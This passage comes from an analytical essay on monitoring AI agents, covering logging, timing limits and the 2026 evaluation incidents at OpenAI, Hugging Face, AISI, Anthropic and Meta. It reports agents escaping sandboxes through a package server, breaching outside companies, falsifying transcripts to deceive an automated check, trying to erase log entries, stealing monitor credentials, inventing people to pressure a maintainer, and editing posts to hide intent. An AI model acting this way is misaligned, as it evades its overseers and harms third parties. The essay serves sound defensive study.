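Alternatively, OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to change an entry already in the log. This fits METR's evidence, since many agents wanted to edit their earlier entries and METR found none that had succeeded. On this reading, the existing entries were unaltered, but some contained false results that the log had received from compromised software. This seems the most likely way to reconcile the two accounts, but a monitor reading those transcripts would have received the false results too. Neither document settles which reading is correct. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking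 its claims was outside the investigation's scope.

The falsified transcripts resemble the shop's log after entry 500. According to METR, an agent had to take certain steps before it could falsify anything, and those steps remained visible in its transcript. After that, it could obscure what it was doing. Recognising those steps would have given a monitor reason to distrust everything that followed, but a monitor that sampled only later entries would have missed them.

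Most of the transcripts METR worked with also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' isolated environments had wiped it. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase incriminating entries, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded during the period it examined.

To estimate how much was missing, METR compared the transcripts with the message board, which was stored on a separate server for software packages. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its sample had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents could also have altered the server's copy, because they had obtained administrator rights over the machines running it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied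 the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

### Moving the record out of reach

The shop has four main ways to make its record more trustworthy, and each depends on something staying out of the intruder's hands.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Capture outside the agent's reach | A record of the calls that really passed the capture point | The recorder is sound, and the agent has no other route to its tools |
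| Append-only remote storage | Entries that nobody can alter or remove once they arrive | The harness's credential cannot delete entries, and entries leave the harness promptly |
| Separate credentials for the monitor | A monitor that a stolen agent key cannot switch off or mislead | The agent cannot reach the place where the monitor's keys are stored |
| Comparison with the log of the service acted upon | Mismatches that expose false or missing entries | The service is sound, and its log reaches the monitor independently |

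The platform that Akidau and colleagues describe records agents' work from outside their reach. Its infrastructure attaches an identifier to each piece of work and passes it along at every hop, from the first market query through the model and tool calls to the broker's confirmation of a trade. The agents do not write these traces, so they cannot leave out a step. Akidau and colleagues call the result tamper-proof, but the protection they describe comes from keeping the recorder outside the agents' reach, and they assume the transcript store is trustworthy. Protecting against an intruder who controls the store would require something else, such as forward integrity or a second copy. They do not report how much time or storage the recording takes. They mention VET, a related system that produces cryptographically verifiable traces of what an agent executed.

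For most agents, remote storage is a better first step than forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, and say that a machine with a reliable, fast connection should send each log entry to a remote machine as it is written. An agent's harness usually has such a connection because it has to reach the model. If it uploads its log every ten seconds, an intruder can destroy at most about ten seconds of past entries. Forward integrity then covers the entries still waiting on the local machine, which could be many if the connection fails. Neither measure helps with an entry that a compromised harness never writes.

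The OpenAI incident shows why a monitor needs its own credentials, stored separately from those of the systems it monitors. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stored them for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, these included sensor credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, which had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not say that the agents used the sensor credentials, but the same break-in had reached both the monitored systems and part of the monitoring system. If such a credential allowed its holder to stop a sensor from reporting or to send false events in its name, the monitor's record would be no more reliable than the agent's own.

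Someone also has to carry out the checks. During the incident, the agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. METR counted at least 19 agents that posted keys to do so, and it also found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

Of the four remedies, comparison with the service's log is the most direct test of whether an entry is true. But it covers only facts that the service records, which don't include the condition of the goods, and a fraudulent refund appears in the payment ledger only after the shop has paid it.

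## Why can the monitor not stop an action already taken?

An out-of-band monitor's alert comes too late to stop the first wrongful refund, but the shop can give its staff a way to halt the agent when the alert arrives. Between 2000 and 2012, computer scientists worked out much of what a monitor with an off switch can guarantee for ordinary programs.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and most operating system access controls do. Such a mechanism observes the steps so far and the next one, but not later steps or what the program might have done in other runs. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired by any later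 step.

Let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first *i* steps, and *P* the set of runs that obey the rule. *P* is a safety property if

for every run σ outside *P*, there is some *i* such that no continuation of σ[..i] is in *P*

"Never refund the same charge twice" is a safety property. If the support agent refunds a charge and later refunds it again, it breaks the rule at the second refund, whatever it does next. To enforce the rule, a mechanism needs only a list of the charges already refunded. It compares each refund request with the list and halts the agent before a repeated request reaches the payment service.

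Other sensible rules are not safety properties. An agent never definitely breaks the rule "every overcharged customer eventually gets a refund", because the refund could always come later. Schneider also rules out exact bans on information flow. Whether an email reveals something about another customer depends partly on what the agent would have written if that customer's data had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A mechanism can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all email once the agent has opened another customer's account.

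A policy must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that alone is not enough. Schneider also assumes that the mechanism receives correct and complete input, that the program cannot tamper with it, and that it has enough control to stop the program before the bad step. A compromised harness can undermine the first two assumptions. An out-of-band monitor lacks the necessary control even when everything else works.

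Schneider uses time as an example of something a monitor cannot control. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, since a violation can be detected as soon as the limit passes. But halting the program does not stop the clock, so it cannot prevent the violation.

### Actions that a mechanism can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this exception into a general theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which a mechanism can prevent by halting the system, and only-observable ones, which it cannot prevent. If an only-observable action breaks a rule, the mechanism can only detect the violation.

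They illustrate the difference with two rules. The first forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. A mechanism can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. The second requires the system to fulfill each user request within three units of time. This rule is violated when the clock passes the deadline, and no mechanism can enforce it because none can stop the clock. The shop could likewise enforce "no refunds for three days after a customer reports a stolen account", but not "answer every ticket within three days".

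Basin and colleagues' definition of safety therefore also requires that the steps σ[..i] that settle the violation not end in an only-observable action. The mechanism must have had a chance to prevent the step that broke the rule.

A refund is controllable for an in-path check but only observable for an out-of-band monitor, because the payment service pays the money whether or not the monitor has read the request. The same is true of every other action the agent takes. With no controllable actions, the only σ[..i] that meets the added requirement is the empty run, before the agent has done anything. The monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every possible run already obeys it or the rule forbids running the agent at all.

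Basin and colleagues note that other researchers have modelled mechanisms that insert or suppress actions instead of only halting the program. Even such a mechanism can suppress a refund only if it receives the request before the payment service does.

An off switch gives the monitor some control, but only after a delay. Suppose the shop can always stop its agent within an hour of the first warning sign. Refunds during that hour are observable but not controllable, so the shop can enforce "no refunds more than an hour after the first warning sign" but not "no wrongful refunds".

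### The timing condition

Whether a delayed stop prevents a particular harm depends on how much warning there is. A monitor can prevent the harm only if

detection lag + response time < time from the first visible sign to the irreversible effect

The first visible sign is the earliest event in the record that would justify an alert. Detection lag is the time from that event to the alert, and response time is the time from the alert until the agent stops. If the first visible sign is the harmful action itself and its effect is immediate, no time passes between the sign and the harm, so no monitor is fast enough to prevent it.

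Suppose the shop's monitor reads the log every 10 minutes, and staff need 20 minutes to stop the agent. A compromised agent opens the accounts of 50 customers who have no open tickets and is set to start emailing their details to a stranger 40 minutes later. Staff stop it within 30 minutes of the first account lookup, so no email goes out. If the agent instead emails each customer's details as soon as it opens the account, the first email leaves within seconds, and others follow until the agent stops.

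Detection lag includes the time the log takes to arrive and any time the monitor spends waiting for more evidence. Response time includes finding someone to read the alert, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it. At OpenAI on 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and responders began stopping the test runs 2 hours and 54 minutes after that.

The day of the week can also matter. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruding agents spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

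Stopping the model may also leave some of its work running. A scheduled job can start after the agent has exited, and a key the agent has already passed to someone else remains usable until its owner revokes it. If the irreversible effect depends on such a job or key, the response time has to include the time needed to disable it.

With prompt injection, the last safe moment to act can come before any visible sign of an attack. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used computer-checked proofs to analyse agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted text. In one example, the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret. It can send messages, but its plan includes a "lock" that removes this ability for the rest of the run. If it locks after reading both, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the secret first. Locking after the email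 but before the secret protects the secret, but the agent can still leak private data that was in its memory from the start. Only locking before the email prevents both leaks however the model responds to injected instructions, assuming that each instruction triggers a single call.

At that point nothing suspicious has happened, so a monitor that waits for evidence would not apply the lock yet. But locking early would stop an agent from answering the email when it needs to, which would affect the shop's support agent on nearly every ticket. Dongol's results concern data leaks and don't cover an injection that makes an agent cause harm without revealing anything, such as by paying a wrongful refund.

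### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The timing condition concerns irreversible effects because an operator can still repair or limit other effects after the alert. An action is reversible if the operator can fully restore the earlier state, compensable if the operator cannot undo it but can offset or limit the harm, and irreversible if neither is possible. The July intrusion included all three kinds of action, according to OpenAI's description.

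| Class | In the Hugging Face intrusion | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Agents opened a draft proposal to change the company's code, and closing it left no change in the released software | The agent marks an open ticket as resolved |
| Compensable | Agents stole credentials, which Hugging Face could replace | The agent pays $40 to a customer whom the shop can charge again |
| Irreversible | Agents copied private code repositories | The agent emails one customer's details to another |

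One action can have effects in more than one class. The draft proposal also triggered an automated process that sent a signal over the network, and closing the proposal could not recall the signal. If the shop's monitor classified actions by their names alone, it could overlook such side effects.

Compensation also becomes less effective with time. Replacing a stolen credential prevents further use of it but doesn't undo what the thief has already done. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left on a package server and used it to create a new administrator credential that the server accepted. Responding to a stolen key after a slow alert can still help, but each extra hour gives the thief more time to cause harm that the owner can't offset. A wrongful refund also becomes harder to offset with time if the recipient can withdraw the money and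 disappear.

### What agents can do in an hour

OpenAI's rules since the incident give some idea of how long detection and response might take at a well-resourced company. Monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts page responders at any time of day, and the responders can end the experiment immediately. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

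A response that meets both targets can therefore take an hour, plus the time needed to carry out the pause. The first 30 minutes start only when the activity surfaces, so the target doesn't limit how long the activity can go unnoticed. Many responses will presumably be faster. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

Agents can take many actions in that time. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the attack, records 17,613 actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Over those nearly 108 hours, the average was 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

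The same count covers the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its wording on the duration. Dividing the count by two and a half days would overstate the rate, giving about 290 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

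The pace also varied widely. The technology company noze reports 1,135 actions on 10 July, the quieter of the two days before the break-in, and 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems (*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026).

| Period | Average interval | Actions in 5 minutes | Actions in 30 minutes | Actions in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
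| 10 July | 76 seconds | 4 | 24 | 47 |
| Whole campaign | 22 seconds | 14 | 82 | 163 |
| 11 July | 11 seconds | 27 | 160 | 320 |

An hour's delay on the busiest day would therefore have allowed about 320 more actions. The true number may be higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. There would have been fewer than 320 separate harms, since much of the activity was reconnaissance and Hugging Face grouped the full set of actions into about 6,280 clusters of roughly three each.

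These figures also don't measure the speed of a single agent. METR and Redwood Research describe about 1,200 agents working in separate isolated environments between 7 and 13 July, though some may not have contributed to the actions Hugging Face counted. When agents share credentials and discoveries, as these did, stopping one may barely slow the rest. The relevant response time is therefore how long it takes to stop every agent that can still complete the harmful action, and an alert about one agent may not identify the others.

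### Long campaigns and single acts

A monitor cannot stop the action that triggers its alert, but it may be able to stop the actions that follow, which can be nearly all of them in a long campaign. At the average rate, the agents would have taken about 163 of the 17,613 actions, or less than 1%, if someone had stopped them an hour after the first action that Hugging Face recovered.

The worst effects came late. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face production system at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 50 hours after the first recovered action. They copied the private repositories on 13 July. An alert on 10 July would have come too late to prevent some of the harm, because the agents had already broken into another organisation's systems, but it could have kept them out of Hugging Face.

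OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an hour to respond would have been enough. But OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and a page helps only if someone then stops the run. In June, on-call staff investigated an earlier alert about the test agents and advised that stopping the run was not required. The new rule makes this less likely because it tells staff to pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

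At 04:35, the agents uploaded the malicious dataset that exposed those first secrets three minutes later. If the upload had been the first visible sign, the same one-hour response would have been 20 times too slow. Even a five-minute response would not have prevented the disclosure, though it might have limited what the agents did with the secrets. How early a campaign shows up in the record can therefore matter more than how quickly staff respond.

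An attacker who knows about the delay can also plan around it. Suppose a compromised support agent pays an accomplice four wrongful $40 refunds every hour for ten hours. If the shop stops the agent an hour after the first refund, the shop loses $160 instead of $1,600. But if the accomplice arranges for all 40 refunds to go out in the first minute, the monitor saves the shop nothing unless the shop can get the money back. With a limit of four refunds an hour, the monitor could again reduce the loss, but the limit would have to be in the execution path, where the fifth refund can be refused.

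## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show?

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Meta each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the first three organisations' cases, the agents had been acting for hours, days or months before anyone stopped them. Meta has said little about timing. Such delays are expected if the argument against out-of-band monitoring is right, but they had different causes, some of which had little to do with where the monitor was placed.

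### OpenAI's warnings before the breach

OpenAI's agents worked in isolated environments and could install software from an internal package server. On 8 May, one of them received a task that needed online files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package server, failed, and left a file there by accident. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May, agents used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, an internal team observed an agent using the board and noticed disallowed internet access.

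People at OpenAI had therefore seen both behaviours about six and a half weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. The board stayed up, and a new, highly persistent model trained with access to it. Shutting the board down later could not reverse the effect of that training. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates the start of the training to 11 June. The model later drove most of the intrusion.

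A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an automated alert on 27 June, roughly a day after agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server. It had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to a cybersecurity evaluation and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

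Responders could reconstruct from the record what the agents were doing, and stopping the run that day would have ended it two weeks before the breach. They understood a good deal but misjudged how much it mattered, so neither a lack of visibility nor delay alone explains the failure. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the signs may have been hard to judge because an evaluation that asks agents to attack software will produce signs of an attack even when it is working as planned.

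An in-path check might not have stopped the agents either, since staff who saw no need to stop the run might also have approved its actions. Making the agents wait for approval could have gained a few hours, but the decision not to stop the run lost far more time. Responders did not begin permanently stopping these evaluations until 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

The next warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that the agents had administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, almost nine days after the agents had gained that control. Agents that used the server less heavily might have kept control for longer.

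Responders took the server offline the day they recognised the takeover. They revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents were still looking for others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June. A week later, any record they made of it either had not reached the people who needed it or had not made clear why the board mattered.

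### Eleven days without an alert

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got around them through the package server. OpenAI does not say whether the block alerted anyone, and its account lists no alert about the agents between 5 and 19 July. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a new message board in that period, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face production system at 04:38 on 11 July, ran their first commands on its servers at 16:07 that day, and copied private code in the early hours of 13 July.

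The agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research workloads such as these evaluations. During the same period, the agents falsified transcripts to fool an automated check. As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran that check, so the falsified transcripts cannot explain the lack of alerts.

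OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about a different internal model, which was attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure during a separate evaluation. The monitoring tool detected unusual calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents are reading 956 secrets, including the monitoring tool's own sensor credentials | 2 h 40 min |
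| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath their container | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The alert came early enough to protect at least the secrets. Stopping the runs within an hour would have ended them by 13:03, well before the agents were reading the secrets. Instead, the first stops came at 17:37, which gave the agents time to go further. OpenAI did not report the wider family of research models shut down until 23 July, and it found one more version still running on 29 July.

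OpenAI learned of its part in the breach partly by accident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI wrote the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

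OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But according to the later technical report, the team had discovered a different attack by OpenAI's agents, and evidence from the victim helped connect those agents to the breach nine days after it began.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face credits its detection to a system in which a language model separates real signals from noise in security data. Several signals together revealed the compromise. Hugging Face announced on a Thursday that it had detected the compromise "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July, the day its team cut off the agents' network access. The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked.

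According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity as they should have, so nobody connected them in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the company's controls blocked numerous attempts over several days without anyone reacting. A blocked attempt is an unusually good warning because it comes before the harm, but it is easy to ignore because the block worked. Here, in-path checks produced evidence that staff could have used to act before the agents did harm.

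The agents also made the logs harder to read by encoding the stolen material they sent through public websites. The traffic was still in the logs, but noze reports that a plain search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode it.

When investigators tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack logs, the models refused, apparently because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware and says it finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The attack had already been detected by then, but a company that relies on a hosted model to interpret its alerts could meet the same refusal during an attack.

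### The UK test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

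Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files, some with harmful contents, directly to real people, and left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

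The incident began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. That is a very good response time, but nobody had noticed the incident for about three days before the alert.

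The alert also depended on the agent choosing to use Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the code. An agent that kept to ordinary connections could have continued for longer. AISI concedes that general monitoring caught the traffic "after the fact", and that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but its own monitor contributed little to that outcome. The project could not adopt the code without approval, and the maintainer refused it, so the project's own in-path check stopped the most serious attempt. No such check applied to the messages. The agent had already sent them when the alert came, so the outcome depended on how the recipients reacted. One person suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases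 the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

### Anthropic's old transcripts, and Meta

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

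Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied environments with working internet access, so the agents did not have to escape to reach real systems. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude, across four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it recognised in its reasoning that the system was real and carried on, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have had clear evidence of this.

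Anthropic had been checking only some of its transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs in all. If a reviewer examines a random fraction *s* of runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is about

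1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

Anthropic does not give the sampling fraction. A 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Two of the incidents consisted of a single run each, so a 10% sample would have had a 10% chance of including each of them.

In one of those single runs, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, far quicker than any of the AI developers managed. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI doesn't wait for a scan before making packages available, so even an automatic response could only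 limit the number of victims.

In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped without a monitor intervening, after concluding that the target was real.

Less is known about the incident at Meta, and not yet enough to judge the company's monitoring. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. In a letter of 7 August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked when and how Meta first detected the activity, and whether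 its staff had monitored the evaluations in real time.

### Which premises the cases support

The argument has three premises: a monitor depends on its record of the agent's activity, a compromise can affect that record, and the agent's actions take effect without the monitor's approval. The incidents support some of these premises better than others.

| Case | How the party noticed | How late | What happened next | What the case supports |
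|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | About a day after agents gained administrator rights | Staff let the run continue | No premise directly, because people misjudged a correct alert |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Server outage | Nine days after agents gained those rights | Server offline the same day, tests resumed two days later | Actions do not wait |
| Breach of Hugging Face, at OpenAI | Credentials found during another investigation | Nine days after the first secrets leaked | OpenAI blocked the evaluation | A monitor depends on its record, and none was reading the agents' reasoning |
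| Breach of Hugging Face, at the victim | Several signals taken together | About two days after the first secrets leaked | Staff cut off access on 13 July | Actions do not wait |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Alert about identity systems | Unclear | First stops after 5 h 34 min | Actions do not wait, and a compromise can reach the monitor's credentials |
| AISI | Alert about outgoing traffic | About three days | Runs ended within an hour | Actions do not wait |
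| Anthropic | Review of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Tests stopped on the first day of the review | Actions do not wait |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Investigation | Nothing yet |

The incidents provide strong evidence that agents can take irreversible actions before anyone responds. AISI's response took an hour and OpenAI's took five and a half hours, but in both cases the agents had done things their operators could not undo before the response began.

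There is also evidence that a compromise can affect the record. OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls, encoded stolen data and obtained the monitoring tool's credentials, and AISI's agent rewrote its public posts. But none of this explains why the organisations noticed so late. In most of these cases, the evidence was available, but nobody was reading it, or somebody read it and did not act. A company with a similar setup would probably have benefited more in 2026 from reading its existing records sooner than from collecting better ones.

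The misjudgement in June also shows that the argument leaves out the need for someone to believe the alert, even when it is prompt and accurate. Anthropic describes a similar failure with its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use. If the person who receives an alert decides to do nothing, the response time in the timing condition becomes as long as the agent keeps acting.

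### Would OpenAI's other monitors have caught it?

OpenAI makes one claim about a monitor that pages staff and another about a reviewer that acts before a tool call runs.

OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning since July, and says the present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is believable because, by OpenAI's account, the agents were highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the scorer. METR also found that agents working hard to falsify their actions made little effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. A model that had learned to tailor its reasoning to the monitor would be harder to catch.

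The claim is also more modest than it sounds. A page at 04:38 on 10 July would have come a full day before the first secrets leaked, but more than two days after the agents regained internet access. By then they had run commands on another company's customer system and used a leaked account at a different organisation to store data. OpenAI may mean a much earlier page, but it doesn't say when.

It also gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can judge how staff would have treated the page. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If the monitor had checked 20,000 honest runs and wrongly paged on one in a thousand, staff would have received 20 false pages alongside the real ones. They had already let a real alert pass in June, when far fewer agents were attacking anything. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it offers no independent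 support for the claim.

The other claim concerns "auto-review", a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Because the check is in the execution path, it could have blocked actions in June without anyone on call having to agree that they were serious.

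"Most" is vague, though, and OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested, what share of the dangerous actions the reviewer missed or how often it objected to harmless ones. The missed actions matter because the agents were persistent and shared what worked. If the reviewer stopped nine in ten attempts at some step and 50 agents each tried it once, about five would succeed, and any one of them could share the result with all the others in a single post on the message board.

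Testing a reviewer on old transcripts can make it look worse or better than it would be in use. An early block in a live run could have prevented everything that followed, including some of the later misses. But a blocked agent would have tried something else, and the transcript can't show what. The reviewer is also restricted to calls that need elevated permissions, so it might never have examined the posts on the first message board, which agents built with credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw.

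The second claim matters more if it holds up, because a reviewer that stopped even a fair share of the early actions would have slowed the agents while somebody investigated. The evidence for both claims is a company's brief account of how its newer safeguards would have performed on an incident it had already studied.

### What the sample leaves out

The agents in these incidents were all working on cybersecurity tests, so how often they misbehaved is weak evidence of how often customers' agents will. They mostly had safeguards switched off and instructions to break into something, whereas an ordinary support agent has no such instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that putting its models in the Codex harness with its usual instructions could cut their tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the baseline. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models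 would have blocked the behaviour it found.

Broken tasks also contributed. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI had sometimes mistakenly led its agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. This problem could carry over to ordinary work more easily than the missing safeguards, because businesses also give agents impossible tasks by accident. An agent first probed OpenAI's package server in May while trying to complete a spreadsheet.

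The delays may not be typical of other deployments either. These incidents happened during evaluations, where monitoring was weak and where OpenAI and Anthropic had put less effort into it than they had for their internal coding agents. There are also fewer independent cases than disclosures. Anthropic and Meta used the same testing company and had the same fault, and Anthropic looked for incidents only because of OpenAI's.

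The largest gap in the list is incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. A crashed server, a port sweep and a Tor connection are easy to notice, and agents that avoided such things would be missing from the list. Retrospective reviews can find some of them. OpenAI's review found a few more accounts that its models had accessed in other evaluations, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned around 40,000 old transcripts. But a review of transcripts will miss anything an agent kept out of them, so the lack of a case in which tampering defeated a monitor is weak evidence that this doesn't happen. The list also undercounts monitors' successes, because when an alert leads someone to stop an agent before it does any damage, there is usually no incident to disclose.

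## How well do after-the-fact monitors at AI companies work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how they monitor the agents they use internally. The figures give a fair idea of how much the monitors read, but a much weaker idea of how many harmful actions reach a person who recognises them as harmful.

### From transcript to reviewer

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a language model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's tool use and reasoning. The model looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers. According to Blockchain News, the monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends and sorts its findings by severity.

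Those 30 minutes start when the session ends, not when the agent acts. If an agent leaked a file one hour into a six-hour session, the monitor could meet its target and still raise the alert five and a half hours after the leak.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text. The next three are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people decide how to respond. This layering lets a company run a check that uses little compute on nearly everything and reserve the more compute-intensive checks for the few cases that remain.

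Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August, describes a similar pipeline. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's guide to the report, two Claude models monitor internal traffic. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, who review them by hand.

The filtering stages make the reviewers' workload manageable, but each stage can miss attacks, and later stages cannot recover them. The pipeline therefore catches no more attacks than its weakest stage.

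### How much do the monitors read?

Anthropic's monitors read very different shares of its internal traffic.

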